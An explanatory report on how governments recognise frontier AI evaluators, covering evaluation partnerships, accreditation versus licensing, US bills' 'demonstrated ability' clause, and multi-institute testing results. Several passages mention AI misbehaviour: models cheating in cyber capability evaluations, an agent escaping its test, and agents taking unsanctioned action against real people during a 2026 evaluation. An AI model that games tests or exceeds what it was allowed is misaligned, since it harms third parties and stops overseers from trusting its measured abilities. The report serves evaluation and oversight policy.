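# Who may evaluate frontier AI: how governments recognise capable evaluators and consortia

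## What is a frontier AI evaluation partnership, and why must someone decide who is capable?

A frontier AI evaluation partnership is an arrangement in which the developer of a very capable AI model lets outsiders test it, often before release, and a government either takes part or relies on the results. Some partnerships involve only a developer and a government institute. Others add an outside evaluator, which can be a company, charity or university group that tests models it did not build. No developer will give an unreleased model to everyone who wants to test it, so somebody has to judge which organisations are fit for the work. A government that makes this judgement, by signing an agreement or granting a licence, gives the organisation a form of recognition.

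A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is nowhere near it now. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, applies the word to models with "cutting-edge capabilities". Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and some set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Computing power is only a rough guide, however. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, said that it used this measure to pick models for testing but that it could miss risky ones.

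An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, a government may want to know whether a model could break into computer networks. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes between finding a weakness in software and exploiting it, and a common exercise called "capture the flag" tests both skills. The tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable computer system, and the model must break in and retrieve it. The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute then set a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thought would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the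 attack in three of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it reached the cap, so the score partly reflects the tester's budget. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability elicitation, which they do through better prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Much of the difference between strong and weak evaluators lies in how well they do this.

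### What each party brings and gets

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives. In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked for a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. It also asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers and the results of their internal tests. Without this access, a tester who asks for help with an attack and is refused learns something about the refusal but very little about what the model could do for a person who got round it.

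In exchange, the developer gets a check on its safety claims that outsiders have more reason to believe than the developer's own checks, specific attacks to defend against, and expertise it lacks. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's partnerships as a way to combine government knowledge of security with its own experience of running AI systems at global scale.

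The government body mainly contributes knowledge of who might use a dangerous ability and how. Evaluators need this knowledge to decide whether an ability is dangerous, and the details are often secret. A government can also bring legal authority, though the American and British institutes currently rely mostly on cooperation. In return, the government gets early warning of what a model will make possible, which gives it time to prepare.

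The outside evaluator brings testing skill and a view, independent of the developer and the government, of which risks to test for and how. In return it gets access it could not otherwise have, and perhaps income, publications or a reputation. Scale AI, for instance, partnered with the US institute to develop new tests. Under the plan, a developer could take the tests once, with Scale, and choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Non-profits also take part. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a research and development agreement with one called OpenMined.

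### The British and American institutes

This report refers often to two government bodies. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates from the November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Within its first year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working with it to test their most advanced models. In February 2025 it changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security". It is not a regulator and, as Eastern Eye notes, neither approves nor bans models. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system that August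 but would not rule out legislation.

Its American counterpart also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, and has changed its name twice since. NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. President Trump then issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. NIST now gives the centre a matching name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the centre's reports up to the summer of 2026 use the older initials, CAISI.

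CAISI's task is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security, prioritising cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

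The renaming matters because an agreement with an institute lasts only as long as the institute does. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write CAISI into law, told a hearing that it was unhealthy for every administration to set up a new agency, MeriTalk reported.

### Why not let everyone test?

An evaluator of an unreleased model holds a company's most valuable product, possibly with its safeguards off, and may finish the test with a working record of how to misuse the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) restricts this material even among its own staff. It divides staff into groups by role, keeps a named list for each group, and uses code names for the main companies and for every pre-release test. Publication needs the same care. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian argument for being as open as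 possible about methods, except for chemical, biological and cyber test material and ways round a model's safeguards.

Testing can also do harm directly. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, as it does in such tests to see a model's full capabilities. The institute was one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world, so it seems fair to worry about what might happen at one with less money and practice.

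Time also limits how many teams a developer can brief close to release. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that a light round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the deepest kind of testing, in which human experts probe the model, took several weeks.

The remaining reason is that a weak test can be worse than none. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, others can try to reproduce it. If it finds nothing, the reader has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to bring it out, and the report may look the same either way. Standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that raising the limit changed the ability it measured. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator can also make a model look more able than it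 is, for example by tuning its prompts on the same tasks that it later uses for scoring.

These are reasons not to accept every volunteer, but they don't show that the group of evaluators should be small. UK AISI itself saw great value in many groups approaching the problem from different angles, and a selector who admits only familiar names will lose some of that value.

### Four forms of recognition

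Governments have four main ways to recognise an organisation as fit to evaluate. They differ in who decides, what they check, and what happens if the evaluator falls short.

| Form | Who decides | What they check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The parties that sign | Whatever they think relevant, often without a published standard | A party ends the agreement or lets it lapse; the evaluator can work elsewhere |
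| Contract | The buyer | The bidder's offer and record against the buyer's requirements | The buyer can withhold payment or end the contract, depending on its terms |
| Accreditation | An authorised accreditation body | Staff, methods, equipment and management against a published standard | The body suspends or withdraws accreditation; the work stays legal unless another rule requires accreditation |
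| Licence | A public authority acting under a law | The conditions in that law | The authority refuses or revokes the licence, and the evaluator may no longer do the work |

Most frontier AI evaluation partnerships today rely on voluntary agreements, including the ones behind CAISI's plan to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements are quick to make, but an organisation that fails to get one may never learn why. A licence, by contrast, is a legal permission. An organisation that is refused one cannot do the work at all, so the licensing authority needs criteria it can defend. A 2026 draft bill would have the US government license outside auditors of frontier developers.

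The forms also combine. A buyer can make accreditation a condition of a contract, and a legislature can make it a condition of a licence. This leaves the technical judgement to specialists and the legal consequences to the state.

Accreditation is the least familiar of the four to most people in AI, though laboratories in other fields have used it for decades. NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). Under the process described in NIST's *About NVLAP*, a laboratory applies and pays a fee, assessors visit, and the laboratory corrects any problems they find. It also takes part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results with a reference value. According to NIST's *Accreditation vs. Certification* (2010), a successful laboratory receives a certificate and a "scope", which lists the tests it is accredited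 to perform, and must renew its accreditation after a year. The scope would matter a great deal for AI, because being good at testing a model's hacking ability doesn't show that an evaluator can test its knowledge of pathogens.

### Accrediting an evaluator does not certify a model

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, distinguishes certification from accreditation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Certification is an independent statement that the thing being tested, such as a product, meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a formal demonstration of the testing organisation's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific tasks. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* puts accreditation at the top of the chain, as the check on organisations that certify others.

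A laboratory accredited to test crash helmets has been found competent to measure impacts. Its accreditation is not evidence of any particular helmet's quality, and a competent laboratory will fail many of the helmets it tests. NIST calls its own accreditation "solely a finding of laboratory competence". Its rules require a laboratory that puts the NVLAP symbol on a report to state that the client may not use the report to claim product certification or endorsement by any US government agency.

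AI developers will be strongly tempted to blur the difference between a recognised evaluator and a safe model, because "tested by a recognised evaluator" would look good in a launch announcement. The gap is wider for AI than for helmets, which have an agreed standard to pass. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An accredited evaluator could run its tests on a frontier model flawlessly and still have no agreed threshold for calling the model safe.

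### Competent, independent, trustworthy with secrets

Calling an evaluator "capable" can conflate three things: whether it is competent, whether it is independent of the developer, and whether it can be trusted with secrets. Competence here means being able to design a test, draw out what the model can do, and interpret the result. An organisation can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

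A developer's own testing team may know the model better than anyone and already has access to its confidential information, but it is not independent. NVLAP accredits manufacturers' in-house laboratories, so a laboratory can be recognised as competent without being independent of the manufacturer.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, work by an external body still counts as the provider's own if the body acts for the product's provider and under its control, just as an internal audit does when a consultant carries it out. A "third party" must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user of the product, and regulators and government purchasers are counted among those who represent users. People in AI use the term more loosely and commonly call a government institute a third-party evaluator. This does little harm as long as nobody infers that the institute has no stake in the result.

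Evaluators' independence also tends to erode, because they often depend on contracts and access from the companies they assess. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), said she was hearing from evaluators that they had to be careful because they wanted companies "to let us back in". An evaluator in that position may still be skilled and run sound tests, but it might leave things out of its report.

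Trusting an evaluator with secrets is a more practical matter of secure computers, vetted staff and rules about who sees what. Government security specialists helped UK AISI build its systems, and the institute regularly runs or pays for attempts to break into them. A university group with first-rate researchers and no ties to the industry may have nowhere secure to store an unreleased model.

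## What does "demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" mean in the US bills?

In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed two texts that would write CAISI into law. Both would create a "covered entity" status for organisations the centre would deal with, and tie it to a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate powerful AI systems. Neither text is law, but if enacted, that phrase would help determine who could test models under an agreement with the government and whose information officials would have to keep secret.

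Both texts come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June with four co-sponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that the House Science Committee adopted, defines a covered entity as "an entity or consortium of entities with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term the centre would have to define later.

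The other text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its definition covers a nonprofit entity, a private entity, a consortium of private entities, and "a consortium of nonprofit, public, and private entities with a demonstrated ability" to develop or evaluate advanced AI systems. It is unclear whether the ability test applies to everyone on the list or only to the mixed consortium at the end.

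American courts have one rule of thumb that applies a closing phrase only to the nearest item in a series and another that applies it to the whole series, and judges choose between them by context. Here the context favours the whole series. On the narrow reading, any private company would be a covered entity, while a consortium of universities and AI firms would have to prove its ability. It is hard to see why anyone would want that. The later wording of H.R. 9363, which puts single entities and consortia under one test, also suggests that Obernolte wanted the test to apply generally, but a court might not give much weight to an inference from a different text.

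### What covered status would bring

H.R. 9363 would require the centre's director to set up a process for covered entities to sign voluntary agreements "to conduct classified or unclassified evaluations" of covered systems. The evaluations would test for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The bill has no provision on security clearances, so an evaluator that wanted to do classified work would presumably have to get its staff cleared in the usual way.

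The provision is worded loosely enough to cover two different kinds of agreement. A developer could sign one so that the centre can test its model, or an outside evaluator could sign one so that it can do the testing itself. The bill does not oblige the director to sign with every organisation that qualifies, so covered status is best understood as eligibility to be chosen as a partner.

Confidentiality protections apply even without an agreement. If a covered entity gives the director information to help with the centre's duties, that information is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The director may not publish it without the entity's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the entity's related activities. This is a considerable benefit to a developer, which could show the centre an alarming test result without giving evidence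 to a regulator.

However, the protection has a gap when the information comes from an outside evaluator. Read literally, the clause protects the covered entity that shared the information. If an evaluator tells the director that a company's model can help make a pathogen, the director needs the evaluator's consent before publishing, and the ban on regulatory use covers only the evaluator's activities. The company's own contract with the evaluator might protect the company, but the bill doesn't clearly do so.

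The draft has a similar confidentiality clause but no process for evaluation agreements. Apart from confidentiality, covered entities would mainly get guidelines and voluntary standards for securing AI systems. The ambiguous grammar therefore matters most for confidentiality. On the narrow reading, the clause would protect any private company or nonprofit that gave the centre information, even if it knew nothing about AI.

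H.R. 9363 defines a "foreign adversary" as a country on an existing list in defence law, which names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. An entity located in one of these countries cannot sign an agreement, but it can still be a covered entity. The centre's other duties include evaluating covered systems developed by covered entities in the United States or in a foreign adversary. If the definition of a covered entity left out Chinese developers, that duty would not extend to their models.

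The bar depends on an entity's location, not its ownership. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California could apparently apply, although the director could decline to sign. It is also unclear where a consortium is "located" if one of its five members is in Shanghai.

### What would count as a demonstration?

A developer can prove its ability by building a covered system, but an evaluator has no equivalent product. It can point to published tests, past contracts, or the names of its staff, but a report that finds no danger is weak evidence of skill, and neither bill has a rule for weighing such evidence.

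H.R. 9363 doesn't specify who decides whether an organisation has demonstrated this ability. Presumably the director would, since the director runs the agreement process. A court might also have to decide what "demonstrated" means, for example if a journalist requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and argued that the organisation that supplied them was never a covered entity. The bill has no application form, time limit or register, no appeal for an organisation that the director turns away, and no provision for covered status to expire.

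The director could fill some of these gaps by publishing criteria, but those criteria would not bind anyone outside the centre, because the bill gives the director no regulatory or rulemaking authority. The gaps may be deliberate, since criteria written in 2026 could be out of date within a year and a director with discretion can adjust them. But applicants cannot know in advance what they need to show, and a rejected applicant has little basis for a challenge.

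Other bills use similar wording but go further. The U.S. Senate's *VET AI Act* (2025) requires an outside evaluator to be a "qualified evaluator" with demonstrated expertise in the relevant fields, and to show that it is financially independent of the developer. Another version of the bill leaves voluntary guidelines to determine who is qualified. This still postpones the difficult work of setting a standard, but applicants at least know where to look for it.

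Because the definition says "develop or evaluate", a company that has built a frontier model meets it even if it has never tested anyone else's. Under H.R. 9363, the company could then seek an agreement to conduct evaluations, which the bill does not limit to the company's own systems. Developers could be useful evaluators because they test their own models constantly, and few outsiders have as much practice at elicitation. But testing a rival's model has other requirements, such as working with limited access and having no stake in the outcome, and building a model does not show that a company meets them.

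The most likely explanation for "or" is that the drafters used "covered entity" both for the companies whose models the centre tests and whose secrets it keeps, and for the organisations that might help with the testing. Two definitions would solve the problem, because the one for evaluators could then require evidence of evaluation.

### A test that moves

Under H.R. 9363, the meaning of "demonstrated ability" also depends on the definition of a covered AI system, which does not exist yet. The centre would have 180 days from enactment to publish the definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The definition must identify the characteristics and capabilities of systems with national or economic security implications. The bill sets no computing power threshold.

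The centre would have to exist within 60 days, and its director would have to be in post within three months. For up to three months after that, the director could have a duty to set up agreements but no legal way to tell who qualifies for them. CAISI could continue its existing voluntary agreements, but it would be unclear who benefits from the new confidentiality clause.

After that, the director may update the definition whenever it seems appropriate. Suppose it first covers models that can find weaknesses in software, and a small firm qualifies by testing for that. A year later, the director narrows it to models that can attack a defended network without human help. The firm is as capable as before but may never have tested such a model, and the bill doesn't specify whether it keeps its status. A wider definition would let in developers of cheaper models and the people who test them.

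A newcomer may also face a circular requirement. It needs access to a covered system to show that it can evaluate one, and an agreement is the obvious way to get access to unreleased models. It could instead test released models, which anyone can do, though usually with the safeguards on.

The status also has no defined scope, unlike a laboratory's accreditation. A group that excels at biological testing but has never run a cyber test would have the same status as a group with the reverse skills. The director could write limits into each agreement, and probably would, but the definition does not require them.

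The draft avoids the changing definition by using the phrase "advanced artificial intelligence systems", which it does not define. It defines a frontier model elsewhere as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its definition of a covered entity does not use that threshold.

### Five applicants

The differences are easier to see with particular organisations in mind. The table applies each text to five invented applicants.

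| Applicant | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer in the United States | Covered, because it has built a covered system | Covered on either reading |
| Small testing nonprofit | Covered if it can show that it can evaluate a covered system | Covered automatically on the narrow reading; otherwise it needs similar proof |
| Public university alone | Covered if it can show the ability | Not on the list, unless it counts as a nonprofit |
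| Joint team of a biology laboratory and a software firm | Covered if the team can show the ability | Depends on the laboratory's legal form |
| Developer in an adversary state | Covered, but barred from agreements | Covered if it is a private company; the definition has no limit on location |

Two officials could apply H.R. 9363 faithfully and still disagree about whether the nonprofit has demonstrated ability. If it has six staff and has published careful cyber tests of released models, one official might accept those publications as sufficient. Another might object that the group has only tested models with their safeguards on, so it has shown that it can measure refusals but not the capabilities behind them.

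The draft mentions public entities only as members of a mixed consortium, so a state university applying alone would have to argue that it is also a "nonprofit entity", which the draft does not define. Stanford, a private nonprofit, would be an eligible type of applicant, but the University of California, Berkeley, might not be, however good its researchers were. A government laboratory would have the same problem. H.R. 9363 avoids the problem by using only the word "entity".

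Under the draft, the joint team's eligibility depends on the biology laboratory's legal form, which has nothing to do with competence. If the laboratory is a private company, the two partners form a consortium of private entities, which is on the list. If it is a nonprofit, they form a consortium of nonprofit and private entities with no public member, and it is uncertain whether "nonprofit, public, and private" requires all three. Under H.R. 9363, legal form is irrelevant, but the team may have trouble showing its ability. The laboratory knows pathogens and the firm knows how to test software, but if they have never worked together, the team has no record of its own. The wording seems to require the ability of the consortium as a whole, which would let the partners pool their evidence, but an official could equally ask to see joint work.

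H.R. 9363 gives developers in adversary states a benefit that its drafters may not have intended. Its confidentiality clause protects information supplied by any covered entity, wherever the entity is located. If a Chinese developer chose to send the centre its own test results, the director could not publish them without the developer's consent. The draft's definition does not exclude adversaries either. The draft defines "foreign adversary" but uses an undefined term, "foreign competitor", in the centre's duties.

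### Could CAISI judge the applicants?

A vague test can work if the people who apply it have the time and skill to look closely. CAISI has had little money for this. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The UK's AI Security Institute, by comparison, reports £66 million a year.

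The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. The secretary could hire other staff for the centre under the normal rules, but the 15 well-paid posts probably matter most, because people who can judge a frontier evaluation can also work for the companies that build the models.

At the committee's meeting on the bill, Obernolte offered two amendments. One would have raised the authorisation to $100 million a year, as he called the existing level "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, and the other would have removed the cap on experts. Roll Call reported that he withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure, but did not want it to endanger the bill. The draft includes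 $100 million a year for three years and fees from auditors and large developers, and it does not cap the number of experts.

Funding stayed the same, but the House Science Committee adopted amendments that add to the centre's duties: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of AI that does AI research on its own. The same few experts would be needed for this work and for vetting applicants. The centre would therefore have an incentive to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as a well-known name or an earlier agreement, which favour established organisations.

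### Where the wording came from

The ability test is newer than the rest of the legislation. The legislation's House predecessor, H.R. 9497 of September 2024, would have set up a similar centre with $10 million for its first year. The bill's text, in AGORA's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), includes no covered entities. It barred governments from using information shared by "an entity" to regulate that entity, and this protection applied to any entity. The bill also provided for a consortium whose members, drawn from researchers, companies and civil society, would advise the centre rather than qualify as a team to run evaluations.

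A Senate bill of the same year instead exempted confidential material from public disclosure if it came from a "private sector person", according to the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The 2026 House texts give covered entities both protections, the Senate's on disclosure and the House's on regulation. The ability test may therefore have started more as a way to limit who gets the disclosure protection than as a way to choose good evaluators. That would explain why it is such a weak measure of competence, although the drafters have not published their reasons.

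The history also makes the narrow reading of the draft a little less absurd. If the 2024 House bill protected information from any entity, a 2026 draft that protected any private company would not be a complete break from it.

The staffing dispute goes back at least to the 2024 bills. The Future of Life Institute noted that the House bill allowed 15 special appointments and the Senate bill 30, and called even 30 "extremely restrictive" for the work ahead. Many of the duties in the House draft come almost word for word from the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. That bill would create a CAISI consortium, but it does not define "covered entity" in its terms for the centre.

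### What has happened since June 2026

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The draft's sponsors have split it up. They released all 269 pages on 4 June for comment before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. This bill covers oversight of developers and would license outside auditors.

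The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not include "covered entity" in its general definitions. It requires a large developer to hire a third party for annual compliance audits, and that party must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This standard is still loose, but it applies to one task and specifies one kind of evidence, and building a model is not enough to meet it.

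That leaves H.R. 9363 as the main bill that uses the older phrase, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The 2024 bill lapsed in this way. It passed the committee by voice vote, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among others, but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists no action after that vote.

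## What must an evaluator be able to do, and how can it prove it?

An official applying the "demonstrated ability" test in H.R. 9363, or the EU's "adequately qualified" standard, would need to know which abilities to look for. Evaluating a frontier model takes at least five: knowledge of the hazard, elicitation, test design and statistics, secure computing, and judgement about whether the results support a safety claim. These skills come from different professions, and a team that lacks even one can produce a useless evaluation.

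### How each ability fails

Knowledge of the hazard means knowing what someone would have to do to cause harm, and which steps would stop most people. In biology, much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skills that textbooks barely describe. A team without a biologist might write a quiz on published facts and report an alarming score, even though a lack of those facts is not what stops most people. It might also overlook advice that would help an attacker. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from a test of AI safeguards. The Canadian institute pointed out that prompts about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for misuse in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

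Elicitation can miss abilities or inflate the score. In its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES ranks tuning prompts on the same tasks used for scoring among the most common and serious mistakes. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the team does not look at until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and they leave few tasks for scoring when a test is small. A team with 50 tasks would base its reported score on only 10 to 15 of them.

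An evaluator designing a test must first decide what a score should measure and whether the tasks measure it. It also needs statistics, because models do not give the same answer every time. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other did so in 57%. A team that tries each task once and gives no margin of error is therefore reporting a score that depends partly on chance.

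Secure computing fails most visibly when a model or a record of dangerous answers leaks, or when an agent gets out of its test, as happened at the AI Security Institute in 2026. It can also distort test results, which is harder to notice. NAAIMES advises evaluators to cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it, partly because models look up the answers. But one task that Seah and colleagues used required a file from the internet. The test machine could not reach the file, although it opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

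The fifth ability is working out what a result means. In the same exercise, Canada's institute found that one AI agent protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. The institute noticed that the agent also failed more often to use its tools when working in Farsi, and suspected that it was less able to carry out the attackers' instructions. If so, the result doesn't show that the agent's safeguards work better in Farsi, and the agent will become less safe as its Farsi improves.

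Published guidance covers only part of this list. NAAIMES limits its document to automated tests that use existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It leaves out AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, assessments that need a domain expert, and the interpretation of results, though NAAIMES plans to cover agents next. An applicant could follow the document fully without showing that it understands pathogens or keeps its computers secure. CAISI (2026) released draft guidance for comment, also on automated benchmarks. The AI Security Institute has since published an engineering playbook, and in October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in frontier evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

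### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safe

A model may fail a task in a capability test because it can't do the task, or because it refused, the instructions were unclear, a tool was missing, it reached a token limit, or the scoring program didn't recognise a correct answer. These other faults turn successes into failures, and few faults do the reverse. If a model can complete 40% of the tasks but faults turn a third of its successes into failures, it will score about 27%. Repeating the same faulty test won't correct the score, but it will make the evaluator more confident in it.

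These faults are common even in careful work. Seah and colleagues searched the records of two models' failed hacking attempts for signs of trouble with the test machines, such as timeouts and missing files, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models' scores may therefore be too low. The models could still have solved these tasks by other routes, so the faults did not cause every failure. But in one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts.

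Official results can contain the same kind of error. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared database of test results, compared official records for three models on 14 benchmarks with fresh runs of the same tests. On one benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. The fresh run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score.

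Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and these AI judges also tend to be too lenient. In the Japanese part of the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the AI judge had passed 40 of those 81. For the second model, it passed 19 of the 30 answers that the annotators found unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that they accepted. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so blind marking might have shown more disagreement.

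A model that cheats, or that saw the answers during training, will score too high. Seah and colleagues report an exercise in which both AI judges were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages.

An evaluator that finds no danger should be able to show the officials choosing evaluators how hard it tried, including the prompts it used, its token budget and how often the model refused. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and go deeper if they find a signal. This is sensible budgeting, but light tests are the most likely to miss a signal.

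### When several institutes tested the same model

NAAIMES, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published three joint testing exercises. The first is the most useful for judging evaluators, because three institutes reported scores for the same model on the same tests. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the scores from the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

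| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Set-up for the reading test | Four worked examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

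The mathematics test has 1,319 problems, so chance would typically move a score near 95% by about 0.6 points. Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one, far more than chance would explain. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how long they let it reason. After debugging, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

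Singapore's institute would have failed almost any strict proficiency test on its first score, so a government that admitted evaluators on a single score would have rejected it. But the institute corrected the result within weeks, and later led the second exercise and half of the third.

The British and American institutes got different scores on the reading test because they made different choices about elicitation. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score was more than nine points higher. An evaluator who wants to know how the model performs with ordinary instructions might prefer the British score, but one looking for the limit of a dangerous ability would want the American approach.

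The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether the safeguards of two open models hold up in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia also ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. The most informative results were about grading. The AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. When a French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, only the French annotator thought them detailed enough to act on.

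The third exercise tested AI agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. These rates are clearly worse than in the test of conversations.

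In the other half, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran 119 hacking tasks. They agreed on a common baseline and then each varied different settings, so the exercise compared settings more than institutes. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly changed the results. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that a higher limit changed the measured ability, which suggests they were right. An evaluator that still relied on its experience with 2025 models would now be setting its token limits too low.

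None of these exercises was a proficiency test in the strict sense, because the institutes talked to each other throughout, nobody had a reference value, and the 2024 benchmarks were already too easy to separate the best models. None of the exercises covered biology.

### Disagreement among other evaluators

Most published results come from a single source, so it is hard to say how often evaluators disagree. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold for disagreement in 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters, but in 51.9% of 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure. The higher figure is more relevant to comparing organisations, but it comes from few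 cases, which may be unusual, and the threshold makes no allowance for chance.

Chance can change a test score substantially. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one 95-task test with the same configuration, in which scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. Some of this variation came from the agent and some from the AI judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every run. Two evaluators who each ran this test once could easily have reported scores ten percentage points apart without either making a mistake.

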